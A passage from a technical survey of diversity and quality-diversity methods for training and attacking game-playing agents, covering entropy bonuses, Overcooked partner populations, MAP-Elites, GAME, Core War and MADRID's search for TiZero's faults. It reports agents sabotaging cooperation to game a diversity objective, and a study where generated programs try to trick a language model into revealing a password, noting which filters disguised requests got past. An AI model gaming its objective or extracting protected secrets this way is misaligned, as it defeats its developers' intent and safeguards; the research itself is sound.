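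Population entropy doesn't solve the problem either. Five random agents score the maximum of 1.39 in every state. If the correct agent replaces one of them, the average policy in the corridor chooses correctly 40% of the time, and the population entropy there falls to 1.33. The population then reaches the end whenever the correct agent plays, but it earns a smaller bonus.

### Rewarding rarely visited states

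State entropy does favour the correct agent. Hazan and colleagues increase it with a loop that resembles PSRO without opponents:

1. Estimate how often the current mixture of policies visits each state.
2. Give every state a reward, which is higher for states the mixture rarely visits.
3. Train a new policy to maximise that reward.
4. Add the policy to the mixture with a small weight.

In the corridor, this lets the agent learn in stages. An agent that has learned the first five choices will get the sixth right a quarter of the time by chance, and the next round can reward it for doing so. Hazan and colleagues prove that the mixture approaches the maximum state entropy, as long as step 3 finds a nearly optimal policy each time. For entropy itself, their bound on the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, which may be manageable in a small maze but not in Go.

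*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk and Kamoski, 2026) presents a method that needs less computation but does not remove that problem. The method computes the solution iteratively, which avoids the repeated play in step 1, and the paper tests it in deterministic grid worlds.

Visiting states evenly can also be a poor way to learn about them. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example with a starting state and two end states, A and B. The action TEST always leads to A in one possible world and always to B in the other. RANDOM leads to either with equal probability in both worlds. Trying TEST once reveals which world the agent is in, while RANDOM reveals nothing. But RANDOM spreads visits over both end states, which makes its state entropy higher by γ ln 2, so an agent that maximises state entropy never takes TEST.

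Games also add a difficulty, because the state depends on several players. *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration* (Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli, 2025) extends state entropy to this setting and finds that each way of defining it has advantages and drawbacks. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) distinguishes the entropy of each agent's own observations from the entropy of the whole team's combined observations. Two robots that always move together could each spend equal time in ten rooms, but they would produce only ten of the 100 possible pairs of positions. A bonus for team entropy would reward them for reaching the other 90 pairs, but it is then hard to tell how much each robot contributed.

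Opponents are not teammates, however. Like the occupancy mismatch, a state-entropy bonus for the runner can't make the blockers behave differently.

### Maximum-entropy population training

Zhao and colleagues wanted an agent that could cooperate with people without training on human data. In their version of Overcooked, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, and serve the soup for 20 points. Each cook has six actions, and a game lasts 400 steps. Training has two stages, the first to create varied partners and the second to train the final agent with them:

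1. Start with five agents, and repeatedly pick one at random to play with a copy of itself.
2. At each step, reward it with R − α ln π̄(a|s). The second term is largest for actions that the five agents, on average, rarely take.
3. Save an early, a middle and the best version of each agent, which gives 15 partners.
4. Train a new agent with these partners, choosing those it scores worst with more often.

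Step 4 ranks the partners from easiest to hardest and picks each with a probability proportional to the cube of its rank. The hardest of the 15 therefore plays about 23% of the games, and the easiest about one in 14,400.

The weight α was 0.04 in Forced Coordination and 0.01 in the other four kitchens. At 0.01, the entropy bonus averages at most about 7 points a game, less than half the value of one soup. The table shows the population entropy that Zhao and colleagues measured at three weights. With six actions, the maximum entropy is 1.792.

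| Kitchen | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 0.971 | 1.057 | 1.127 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 1.120 | 1.139 | 1.364 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.878 | 0.840 | 0.996 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.970 | 1.079 | 1.703 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.988 | 1.151 | 1.791 |

A weight of 0.01 changed entropy only slightly, and entropy fell in Coordination Ring. At 0.05 in Counter Circuit, the average policy was almost uniformly random. The five agents could have been very different from each other, but more likely each was nearly random.

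The final agents nevertheless outscored self-play and four other population methods in all five kitchens when partnered with a model of human play. Removing either the entropy bonus or the preference for difficult partners lowered the scores. With real people, the agents did about as well on average as pairs of humans. These results are good evidence that training with varied partners helps an agent cooperate with ordinary new partners.

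The accompanying guarantee is much weaker. Suppose the agent scores at least C with every partner, and a person's probability for every action in every state is within a fraction ε of some partner's. The agent's expected score with that person is then above C(1 − ε)ᵀ, where T is the number of steps. With ε = 0.01 and T = 400, this guarantees only 1.8% of C. The guarantee also doesn't cover people who aren't close to any partner, and an attacker can choose a policy far from every partner's.

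### Partners that sabotage play to look different

In *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) reward differences between partners more directly. Their measure generalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average policy minus the average entropy of the individual policies. The policies that always go left and always go right still score 0.69, but two identical coin-tossers now score 0. They apply the idea to whole trajectories, the sequences of states and actions in a game.

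Lupu and colleagues tested the diversity term on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, by pairing agents from separate training runs. Agents trained individually averaged 23.65 in these pairings. Training with a pool of partners barely changed the average (23.66), but adding the diversity term to the pool raised it to 24.09.

The choice of diversity measure may matter less than the rest of the training method. In *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022), measuring differences in trajectories instead of differences in actions hardly changed the results. But the trajectory measure worked much better in that paper's training method than in its original one.

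In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) point out that both kinds of difference can be trivial. For example, two teams may divide the cooking the same way but walk different routes around the kitchen. They therefore train each new pair to score well together and badly with earlier partners, on the theory that partners who can't work together must be using different strategies.

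Agents can satisfy this objective by sabotage. For example, an agent might start by leaving a plate in an odd place. Its usual partner picks the plate up, but a stranger doesn't, so the agent stops cooperating with the stranger, even though their strategies may otherwise be the same. Other researchers had seen Hanabi agents deliberately play unplayable cards to end the game early.

As a remedy, Sarkar and colleagues begin some training games with a random mixture of moves from the usual pair and from a pairing with an earlier partner. The usual pair takes over at a random moment and tries to score, so an agent that sabotages after an unfamiliar opening loses reward. In a small game with a large penalty for stepping off a line, agents without the remedy stepped off in 16% of games with an earlier partner, and agents given a moderate amount of this training never did. In tests with 25 people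 in one Overcooked kitchen, agents averaged a score of 3.68 with the remedy and 2.48 without it, while self-play agents averaged 2.08.

The remedy doesn't always work. Lauffer and colleagues found that agents trained with it in Cramped Room scored 220 with their usual partners but only 2 with others. The agents stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could serve a dish. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) also reports sabotage under this method in a simpler environment, but less of it when training uses a learned simulation of the game.

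Lauffer and colleagues add a rationality constraint, which requires every policy to be a best response to at least one policy a partner might play. Blocking the dispenser violates the constraint because it is never the best way to score. Under the constraint, the agents scored 240 both with their usual partners and with others. Cramped Room evidently allows few truly incompatible strategies, so the earlier low scores came from sabotage rather than from a variety of strategies.

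The same constraint helped find a real weakness. An agent that scored 240 in self-play scored only 4.6 with a constrained adversary. The agent relied on both cooks moving clockwise, but the adversary moved counterclockwise, which is sensible when its partner does the same.

In a zero-sum game, harming the opponent is already in a player's interest, so Lauffer and colleagues note that the constraint makes no difference to an attacker. The constraint could still be useful for diversity terms, because it would exclude the resigning policy, which is not a best response to anything, but allow the contorted blocker, which wins.

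Even without deliberate sabotage, the most varied partners may not be the best to train with. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind*, used quality-diversity search to create the most behaviourally diverse population in their Overcooked comparison. Agents trained with that population cooperated worse with new partners, and none of the diversity measures tested predicted cooperation well.

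### Disturbances that action entropy can withstand

Action entropy has a stronger theoretical justification than the corridor example suggests. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that it protects an agent against a certain set of changes to its environment. Let p(s′|s, a) be the probability of moving to state s′ in training, and let p̃ be the altered probability, which an adversary chooses. The set contains every p̃ that satisfies

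$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\iint\frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a)}\,da\,ds'\right]\le\epsilon$$

The ratio is large when something that usually happened in training becomes rare. Suppose an action always led to one state in training. If it now leads there half the time, the ratio is 2. If it leads there once in 1,000 times, the ratio is 1,000, and if it never does, the ratio is infinite. The adversary has a total budget of ε for such changes, averaged over the states that the policy visits in training. It can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many.

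If the number of actions is finite, the budget ε is at least T times the policy's average action entropy, so a more random policy has a larger guaranteed budget. A related theorem covers changes to the reward that don't lower it too much.

The guarantee for changed dynamics applies to a reward r only if the agent trains on a more pessimistic reward, (log r)/T plus the entropy of the next state. This entropy can be hard to calculate without a good model of the environment. The guarantee is also only a lower bound on the worst-case return, so it doesn't ensure good performance.

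Experiments support the basic idea. A robot trained with the entropy bonus learned several routes for inserting a peg into a hole, while one trained without it always used the same route. Eysenbach and Levine then searched for the most damaging way to move the hole. Both robots coped with small shifts, only the one trained with the bonus coped with shifts of 1.5 to 2 cm, and neither coped with larger ones. In other tests, the benefit depended on a fairly large entropy weight.

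For any one player, an opponent is part of the environment, so the theorem can also apply to new opponents. An opponent that usually plays like the training opponents but sometimes departs from them may fall within the set the theorem covers. The contorted blocker probably doesn't, because it almost never makes the movements that normal blockers made in training. Action entropy is therefore a reasonable defence against moderately different opponents, but the proof gives little reason to expect protection from an attacker that plays completely differently.

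### Why entropy does well in short games

The best experimental case for entropy bonuses comes from Rudolph and colleagues' comparison of exploitability. They tried 50 settings for each of seven algorithms in every game, then reran the best five settings with new random seeds. Each run lasted 10 million steps. The games were a version of Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games have between 6 and 27 million information states, compared with 936 in Leduc poker.

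The entropy weight strongly affected the three policy-gradient methods that did best. Average results were best with weights between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular software libraries are between 0 and 0.01. Earlier comparisons may therefore have underestimated these methods by setting the weight too low.

PSRO was much easier to exploit. In these games, an exploitability of 1 means that a best response wins every time. PSRO's median over the settings was above 0.98 in each of the four board games, and even the best tenth of settings only reached 0.72 to 0.80. Training each best response on about 20 times as many games made the results worse, probably because fewer policies then fit into the 10 million steps. By contrast, Rudolph and colleagues estimated exploitabilities of about 0.14 and 0.20 for one of the policy-gradient methods in two of these games.

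One reason entropy bonuses suit these games is that players usually need to randomise when information is hidden, and the bonus helps keep self-play from cycling through predictable strategies. PSRO's occasional successes fit this explanation, because they came in the one version of Hex where the first player can always win with a fixed, predictable strategy.

The second reason is that the games are short. On a board with nine cells, a player choosing at random will try any particular sequence of five cells about once in 15,000 games, and a training run can include hundreds of thousands of games. No important position takes anywhere near as many choices to reach as the corridor's 20. The agents still can't visit every information state often in 10 million steps, so they also have to generalise from similar states.

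The comparison doesn't show that entropy works better than a diversity term. Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original PSRO, and they warn that one of its many variants might do better. They also trained PSRO's best responses with a different learning algorithm, which had no entropy bonus. Using the policy-gradient methods inside PSRO would help separate the effect of the population from that of the learning algorithm.

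## How does MAP-Elites build a population of opponents?

Quality-diversity algorithms change which policies survive, rather than adding to the reward as diversity terms and entropy bonuses do. In MAP-Elites, the best known of these algorithms, a policy competes only with others that behave similarly, so a weak policy can survive if no other policy behaves like it. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gave the first detailed account of the algorithm. MAP-Elites requires no gradients, only a way to test each candidate, so researchers have used it on computer programs, robot bodies and decks of cards as well as neural networks.

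### A small grid by hand

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a score and a few behaviour descriptors, and divide each descriptor's range into intervals. The intervals form a grid of cells.
2. Generate some random policies, test them, and store each in the cell that matches its behaviour.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and make a slightly changed copy, or mutation, of the policy stored there.
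4. Test the copy to find its score and its descriptors.
5. Store the copy if its cell is empty. If the cell is full, keep whichever policy has the higher score.
6. Return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the policies are blockers and the score is the share of games in which a blocker stops one fixed runner. The descriptors are average height (low or upright) and average speed (slow or fast), which gives four cells. With invented scores, a short run might look like this:

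| Step | Parent | New blocker | Cell | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | A | Upright, slow | 40% | Stored |
| Start | None | B | Low, slow | 1% | Stored |
| 1 | A | C | Upright, fast | 25% | Stored in an empty cell |
| 2 | C | D | Upright, slow | 47% | Replaces A |
| 3 | D | E | Upright, fast | 20% | Discarded, since C scores more |
| 4 | B | F | Low, fast | 5% | Stored in an empty cell |
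| 5 | F | G | Low, slow | 60% | Replaces B |

The archive now holds C, D, F and G. Its coverage, here the share of cells filled, has risen from 50% to 100%. Researchers often combine coverage and quality in a QD-score, which averages the scores over all cells and counts empty cells as zero. In this run, the QD-score rises from about 10% to 34%.

A search that kept only the best blocker would have thrown B away at the start and never made F. F stops the runner in only 5% of games, but a small change to it produced G, the best blocker of all. However, each cell holds only one policy, so a higher-scoring blocker that lay still in another position would replace G, even if the two exploited different weaknesses.

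Some cells may stay empty because no policy has that combination of features or because the search fails to find one. The algorithm also can't generate a policy for a chosen cell on purpose, because testing a policy is the only way to determine its cell.

### Stepping stones and novelty search

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to decide whether an eight-pixel image contained an object on both its left and right sides. The grid sorted the networks by connection cost and by how modular they were. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more cells than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. It also found better individual networks, even though the ordinary algorithm selects only for the score.

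The likely reason is that good networks often had mediocre ancestors. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four of the stored networks and found that the lineages passed through many regions of the grid. They describe their data as preliminary, but a later study they cite found the same pattern in another task.

Novelty search rewards a candidate for its distance from the behaviours found so far and uses the score only to decide when to stop. Suppose the blockers' heights and speeds each run from 0 to 1, with B at (0.1, 0.1), F at (0.1, 0.8) and G at (0.15, 0.1). F is 0.7 away from B, and G is 0.05 away. Novelty search would reward F far more than G, although G stops the runner 12 times as often.

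This can work better than following the score on deceptive problems, where every route to a good solution passes through worse ones. But in a large space of behaviours, novelty search can mostly explore useless differences. It also needs a record of past behaviours. Without one, the population can leave a region and later return because it counts as novel again, much as self-play in rock-paper-scissors can return to rock.

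An intermediate method, novelty search with local competition, rewards candidates both for being far from their 15 nearest neighbours and for outscoring them. In the image task, it did worse than MAP-Elites on every measure. It also covered fewer cells than random sampling, which Mouret and Clune could not explain.

### Many styles against one opponent

The simplest way to use MAP-Elites in a game is to hold the other side fixed. Perez-Liebana, Guerrero-Romero and colleagues did this in *Generating Diverse and Competitive Play-Styles for Strategy Games* (2021), using Tribes, a turn-based game of armies, cities and research. They wanted computer opponents that were both strong and interesting to play against. Their agent searches ahead using a set of simple scripts, and MAP-Elites varied 11 weights that control which scripts it prefers for research and recruiting units.

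Each candidate played 20 games against the same standard agent. One grid sorted candidates by how often they attacked and by whether their armies relied on archers and catapults or on knights and swordsmen. After 500 mutations, this grid held 30 styles. In a second grid, the cells for candidates that recruited many defensive units and won quickly stayed empty, presumably because a defensive army rarely wins quickly.

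The researchers then retested six of the policies over 500 games each. One policy's win rate fell from 85% to 74% and another's from 75% to 70%, though a third rose from 50% to 58%. A win rate of 75% over 20 games has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and the archive keeps the highest score in each cell, so it tends to collect lucky results. Descriptors can also be wrong when they are measured over so few games. One policy had averaged 39.5 turns to win but averaged 21.6 in the retest, so it had been in the wrong cell.

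Perez-Liebana and colleagues also point out that the win rates were high partly because the search optimised against a fixed agent. The retest used new levels but the same opponent, so it doesn't show how the styles would perform against other opponents. A fixed opponent makes more sense when researchers want to find that opponent's weaknesses. MADRID, for example, searches for situations that an already trained football agent handles badly.

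### Evolving both sides

If the runner is improving too, the scores in the grid go out of date. A blocker may have scored 60% against a runner that fell over by itself, and it would keep its cell over a better blocker that scored lower against a better runner. The descriptors also depend on both players, since a blocker's average speed depends partly on where the runner goes.

Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, deal with this by evolving one side at a time. Their algorithm, GAME, works in generations:

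1. Fix a set of opponents on one side. In the first generation these are random.
2. Give each opponent its own small archive, and run MAP-Elites in all the archives together. Each new candidate plays one of the fixed opponents and competes only for a place in that opponent's archive.
3. Pool the policies from all the archives, group them by behaviour, and take the highest scorer from each group.
4. Make these the fixed opponents for the next generation, and evolve the other side against them.

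Because the archives are separate, the algorithm compares two policies' scores only if both policies faced the same opponent. A short tournament between the old and new opponents also gives each generation some policies to start from.

GAME doesn't need hand-picked descriptors either. An image model called CLIP turns frames from a video of each match into a list of 2,560 numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how different the matches looked. A grid with 2,560 dimensions would have far too many cells, so each archive has a fixed number of cells whose centres can move. A match that looks different enough from the existing centres gets its own cell, and the algorithm removes one of the two centres closest to each other.

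The first test was a battle game with 160 soldiers on each side. Each generation had 100 fixed opponents and 100,000 battles, and the researchers ran each version of the algorithm three times, for 20 generations each time. They compared the best players using Elo ratings, which estimate strength from match results.

A version that ignored the score and kept only novel behaviours had the widest visual coverage by a small margin, but its best players were significantly weaker than the full algorithm's. Another version kept only the highest scorer against each opponent. Its visual coverage was much narrower, and by the end its new policies almost never produced a new ranking of the other side's policies. But its best players were not significantly weaker than the full algorithm's, though they varied more between runs. This comparison doesn't establish Anne and colleagues' conclusion that diversity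 is necessary for finding the best players. The narrower version still faced 100 opponents in every generation, which may have been enough variety to produce strong players.

Evolving both sides produced a recognisable arms race in one of the three runs. The share of red policies that targeted the weakest enemy archer grew from 0% to 40%, while the share of blue policies that healed archers grew from 1% to 30%.

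Anne and colleagues also compared GAME with ordinary one-sided searches that used the same number of matches. In a wrestling game between soft-bodied robots, the one-sided search evolved robots against a fixed set of random opponents. It reached 42.5% visual coverage, compared with 38.8% for GAME, but its best robots were significantly weaker. A robot scores by staying closer to the centre of the arena than its opponent does. Becoming even faster doesn't raise a robot's score against a slow opponent, so the search did little to select for speed.

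The other comparison used decks for a simulator of the card game Hearthstone. The one-sided search evolved decks against a single starter deck and filled 62% to 72% of the grid, about twice as much as GAME. But GAME's best 50 decks were significantly stronger in seven of ten comparisons, with no significant difference in the other three. GAME's best decks also did about as well against the starter deck as those from the one-sided search, although they had not evolved to beat it.

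GAME covered less of the grid partly because it divided 1,000 cells among 50 opponents, leaving 20 for each, while the one-sided search used all 1,000 for one opponent. But filling more of the grid did not produce stronger decks, because a deck could get a cell by beating one particular weak opponent.

### Choosing opponents by tournament

GAME chooses its next opponents by how their matches looked. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is better to choose them by which policies they beat. Their Ranking method plays every stored policy against every opponent from the previous generation. It then ranks those opponents by difficulty for each policy, groups the policies by these rankings, and keeps the policy with the highest average score from each group.

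For example, suppose three cats have each chased three mice, and higher scores are better for the cat:

| | Mouse 1 | Mouse 2 | Mouse 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| Cat B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Cat C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.50 |

The order of the mice from easiest to hardest to catch is the same for cats A and B, so these cats form one group, however different their chases look. The order is reversed for cat C, so it forms its own group. The method keeps A and C, and the next generation of mice has to escape from both.

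This resembles the payoff novelty used in PSRO, since both compare policies by their results against known opponents. It is less likely to reward losing, because it takes the best policy in each group and the archives have already selected for score. But a weak cat could still advance if no other cat had the same ranking of mice from easiest to hardest.

The researchers compared Ranking with GAME's original behaviour-based choice, a random choice, and a method called Pareto, which favours policies that no other policy matches or beats against every old opponent. Ranking and Pareto need 50,000 extra matches per generation for their tournaments, so the other two methods got the same number of extra matches for their searches. They ran each method 20 times in each of three games: Pong, a chase between a fast cat and an agile mouse, and a chase with two pursuers and two evaders.

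At the end, the final policies from every method and run played one another. The table gives median results for the chasing side in the two chase games:

| | Ranking | Pareto | Behaviour | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats: win rate of the best cat | 56.7% | 52.6% | 42.0% | 39.5% |
| Cats: expertise | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Cats: robustness | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Cats: coverage | 58% | 56% | 48% | 55% |
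| Pursuers: win rate of the best policy | 48.0% | 45.2% | 37.5% | 41.5% |
| Pursuers: expertise | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Pursuers: robustness | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Pursuers: coverage | 52% | 44% | 54% | 55% |

Expertise measures the whole set. It is calculated by finding the best score that any policy in the set achieves against each opponent, then taking the lowest of these scores. A score above 0.5 is a win. Ranking's score of 0.81 means that for every mouse in the tournament, the set contained a cat that would catch it within about 1.9 seconds of a 5-second chase. With the behaviour-based or random choice, at least one mouse escaped every cat in the set.

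Robustness is the highest worst-case score that any single policy achieves. It stayed below 0.5 for every method, so every cat lost to some mouse and every team of pursuers lost to some team of evaders. Ranking produced much better sets of specialists but hardly improved any single specialist's worst case. Using the set also requires recognising the opponent in time to pick the right specialist. The best cat's robustness of 0.40 may be an overestimate, because the researchers did not train any mouse specifically to beat it.

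Coverage here is the number of different orders in which the policies rank their opponents. It was a poor guide to expertise. Among the pursuers, the random choice had the highest coverage, but Ranking clearly had the best expertise.

Choosing opponents by behaviour was no better overall than choosing them at random. Anne and colleagues attribute this to the behaviour descriptors, which come from a single match and so depend on the opponent in that match. Also, opponents that look different on video may require the same defence. All four methods used the same quality-diversity search, so the improvement came from choosing better opponents for the next generation.

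### Novelty, quality or both?

In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) compared searches for novelty, for quality, and for both in a similar chase. The pursuer is faster but can't turn sharply, and the evader is slower but can turn at will. A language model (GPT-4o) writes each policy as a computer program, which takes the place of mutating a neural network's weights. A single change can therefore replace an entire strategy, for example turning a simple rule into a program that searches several moves ahead.

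The researchers tested four versions, each of which wrote 250 programs per side:

- The quality-only version keeps one program per side. The model sees its latest result and tries to improve it.
- The novelty-only version asks for a program unlike those already stored, and keeps every program that the model judges to be new, however badly it plays.
- The quality-diversity version asks for new programs in the same way. If a program turns out not to be new, it competes with the most similar stored program, and the better one stays.
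- The control version asks for another program without giving any results.

The system finds similar programs by converting each program's code into a list of 64 numbers and comparing the lists. This removes the need for hand-picked descriptors. But it measures differences in code, and two programs with very different code can behave the same way.

The novelty-only search explored widely but had trouble finding good evaders. The quality-only search found the highest-rated evader and good pursuers, but explored less. The quality-diversity search had the highest average QD-score and was the only version whose best programs were strong on both sides. However, the differences between the best programs were not statistically significant.

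The QD-score also favours a search that aims for both quality and diversity. On the 625-cell map used to calculate it, filling 300 cells with programs that win 40% of the time gives a score of 0.19. Filling 100 cells with programs that win 80% of the time gives 0.13, although any of those 100 would be a tougher opponent. A developer who needs varied opponents might prefer the first population, but a high QD-score isn't evidence that any one program is hard to beat.

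The control version also produced strong pursuers, perhaps because the model had learned about such chases from textbooks and public code. Dharna and colleagues therefore tried a less familiar task, in which programs try to trick a language model into revealing a password protected by one of seven levels of defence. The control version never beat level 5 or 6, while the other three versions found programs that beat each of the first six levels. At level 3, the best programs succeeded 70% of the time with either the quality-only or the quality-diversity search, but only 25% with the novelty-only search.

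No version beat level 7, which combines the defences of levels 3 to 6. The archives contained programs that beat each of those defences separately, but none that beat all four. For example, disguising the request worked against the filters on incoming messages but usually failed against the filters on replies.

The system's new defences blocked all 18 of the strong attack programs chosen for the test within ten attempts, and even the control version's defences did so. But the researchers tested the defences only against attacks that already existed, so the result doesn't show how well they would block new ones.

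### Specialists and generalists in Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the grid from the effect of the opponents more clearly. It uses Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. The warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 addresses and take turns executing instructions. Because code and data occupy the same memory, a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code with an instruction that stops it. Some warriors scatter these instructions as bombs, some copy themselves around the memory, and others scan for their opponent before attacking.

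A battle lasts up to 80,000 time steps, and the score rewards both surviving and outlasting the others:

$$\mathrm{Fitness}(w_i)=\sum_{\tau=1}^{\mathcal{T}}\frac{N}{\mathcal{T}}\cdot\frac{A_\tau^i}{\sum_j A_\tau^j}$$

N is the number of warriors, 𝒯 is the number of time steps, and A is 1 while a warrior is alive and 0 after it dies. At each step, the survivors share N/𝒯 equally. If two warriors both survive to the end, each scores 1. If one dies halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the other scores 1.5.

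MAP-Elites searches for each new warrior using two descriptors, the number of parallel threads the warrior starts and the number of memory addresses it uses. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, produces the mutations. It receives a short manual for the game's language and an existing warrior, but not the results of earlier battles, and changes the warrior's code in ways that might improve it. In preliminary tests, larger models did not do significantly better.

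In the first experiment, the researchers ran a separate search of 1,000 iterations against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat 89.1% of the human-written ones and beat or tied 96.3%. A warrior the language model wrote in one attempt beat only 1.7% on average.

The 96.3% includes each specialist's result against the warrior it evolved to beat, so it mainly shows that the search worked. On average, a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of the human warriors. Each came from a search that kept many different kinds of warrior, but all the warriors in that search faced the same opponent.

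In the second experiment, the algorithm started with one of 96 human-written warriors and evolved a champion to beat it, then a second champion to beat both, and so on. This resembles PSRO without the step that solves for a mixture of opponents, because each new warrior fights all the earlier ones together in one battle. Other runs used shorter histories, in which a new warrior faced only the last champion or the last few.

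A champion's generality was the share of 317 human warriors it beat or tied in one-on-one matches. Average generality rose over the rounds for every length of history, even when each warrior faced only the previous champion. Part of this increase may come from longer searching, because every round starts with the earlier champions in its archive. A run with the same number of mutations against one unchanging opponent would have separated the effect of longer searching from that of changing opponents.

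Lengthening the history from one champion to ten had a clearer effect on rock-paper-scissors cycles among the champions, reducing their number by 77%. A warrior that has to beat all of the last ten champions can't succeed by countering only the latest one.

The champions of the 96 runs also gradually became more alike in their results against the human warriors, although the effect was weak and visible only across many runs. Their source code stayed as varied as before. Different code therefore doesn't guarantee different behaviour, which is a reason for caution about Dharna and colleagues' use of code to measure diversity.

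Kumar and colleagues also replaced the grid with a single cell, so that every candidate competed with every other. The search then found weaker warriors in each round, especially in later rounds. Keeping a variety of candidates evidently helped the search find a warrior that could beat the given opponents. But the test measured only success against those opponents, and the 27.9% in the first experiment shows that a grid alone doesn't produce generalists.

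Later warriors also never faced the variety inside the search, because only the champion of each round joined the opponents and the algorithm discarded the rest of the grid. GAME does draw opponents from its archives, and the tournament experiments suggest that the choice of policies matters a great deal. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether adding other warriors from the grid to the history would have made the champions more general.

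One of the researchers' strongest warriors beat or tied 84.5% of the 317 human-written warriors. The other 49 beat it, although nobody wrote them to counter it.

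## Can a quality-diversity search find weaknesses its descriptors do not name?

A designer has to choose the descriptors for a MAP-Elites grid before knowing what the agent's weaknesses are. A grid of heights and speeds, for example, has no separate cell for the contorted blocker's posture. The most direct test of how much this matters is MADRID, the search method introduced in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024). Its grid sorts a football agent's mistakes only by where the ball is.

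### How MADRID searches

The target was TiZero, then the strongest agent available for the full 11-a-side version of Google Research Football. TiZero controls the ten outfield players on its team, and its developers had trained it for 45 days on a large computing cluster.

MADRID runs MAP-Elites on starting positions, called levels, instead of on policies. A level consists of 42 numbers, the x and y coordinates of the ball and the 20 outfield players. The archive sorts levels by the ball's position into a grid that divides the pitch into 160 cells. It keeps a separate grid for each of 51 reference policies, so it has room for 8,160 levels. The reference policies are the game's three built-in bots and 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training. The search makes a new level by adding random noise to the coordinates of a stored one.

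The score is TiZero's regret, meaning how much worse it does than the best possible policy would from the same position:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\theta)=V^{\theta}(\pi^*,\pi_T)-V^{\theta}(\pi_T,\pi_T)$$

Here θ is the level, π_T is TiZero and π* is the optimal policy. V is the average result for the first policy in the brackets when it plays against the second, counting 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 for no goal. Play stops at the first goal or after 128 of a full match's 3,000 steps. Since nobody has the optimal policy, MADRID puts a reference policy π_R in its place:

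$$\widehat{\mathrm{Regret}}(\theta,\pi_R)=V^{\theta}(\pi_R,\pi_T)-V^{\theta}(\pi_T,\pi_T)$$

Both terms have TiZero as the opponent and start the players in the same places, so the second term corrects for how good the position is. If the ball starts in front of an open goal, the reference policy and TiZero will both score, and the regret is 0. Suppose instead that the reference policy scores in three games out of four and TiZero in only one, with no other goals. The regret is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A search that only looked for goals against TiZero would fill up with positions that TiZero could not defend however well it played.

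An optimal policy does at least as well as any reference policy, so with enough games the estimate is a lower bound on the true regret. Samvelyan and colleagues used only four games per estimate, so chance can change the result a lot. If both policies score from some position half the time, there is a 1 in 256 chance that the reference policy scores in all four of its games and TiZero in none, which would give an estimated regret of 1 when the true difference is 0. Since each cell keeps its highest score, the archive probably overstates regret somewhat, just as the archive of strategy-game styles overstated some win rates.

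### What the search found in TiZero

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two random baselines. One generated random levels and kept no archive. Its average regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero is better than the reference policies from most random positions. The other kept the archive but filled it with new random levels instead of altered copies of stored ones. It did about as well as MADRID at first and then fell behind. Altering levels where TiZero already did poorly was evidently more productive than generating new ones at random.

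In about 90% of the levels that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time within only 128 steps. One level had an estimated regret of 1.75, close to the maximum of 2. The reference policy usually or always scored from that position, while TiZero usually or always conceded when it played the same side.

The researchers watched the levels with the highest regret and described 11 kinds of fault. TiZero often passed to teammates who were clearly offside, and it sometimes shot into its own goal without any pressure. One player ran back and forth in one spot with the ball. TiZero's players also sprint all the time, even when shooting, which makes them miss easy chances. Sprinting also hurts their defence, because they try to block an opponent's path instead of tackling. In one level, an opponent walked the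 ball past three defenders and scored.

The slow-moving opponent is the clearest exploit on this list, since TiZero loses because of how its opponent plays. Most of the others are mistakes that TiZero makes from the starting position against a copy of itself. An attacker could still benefit from those mistakes, but would first have to get TiZero into similar positions.

### Why the ball's position was enough

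None of these faults is a location on the pitch, and the grid measures only 2 of a level's 42 coordinates. The search could find them anyway because the regret score depends on everything that happens in the game.

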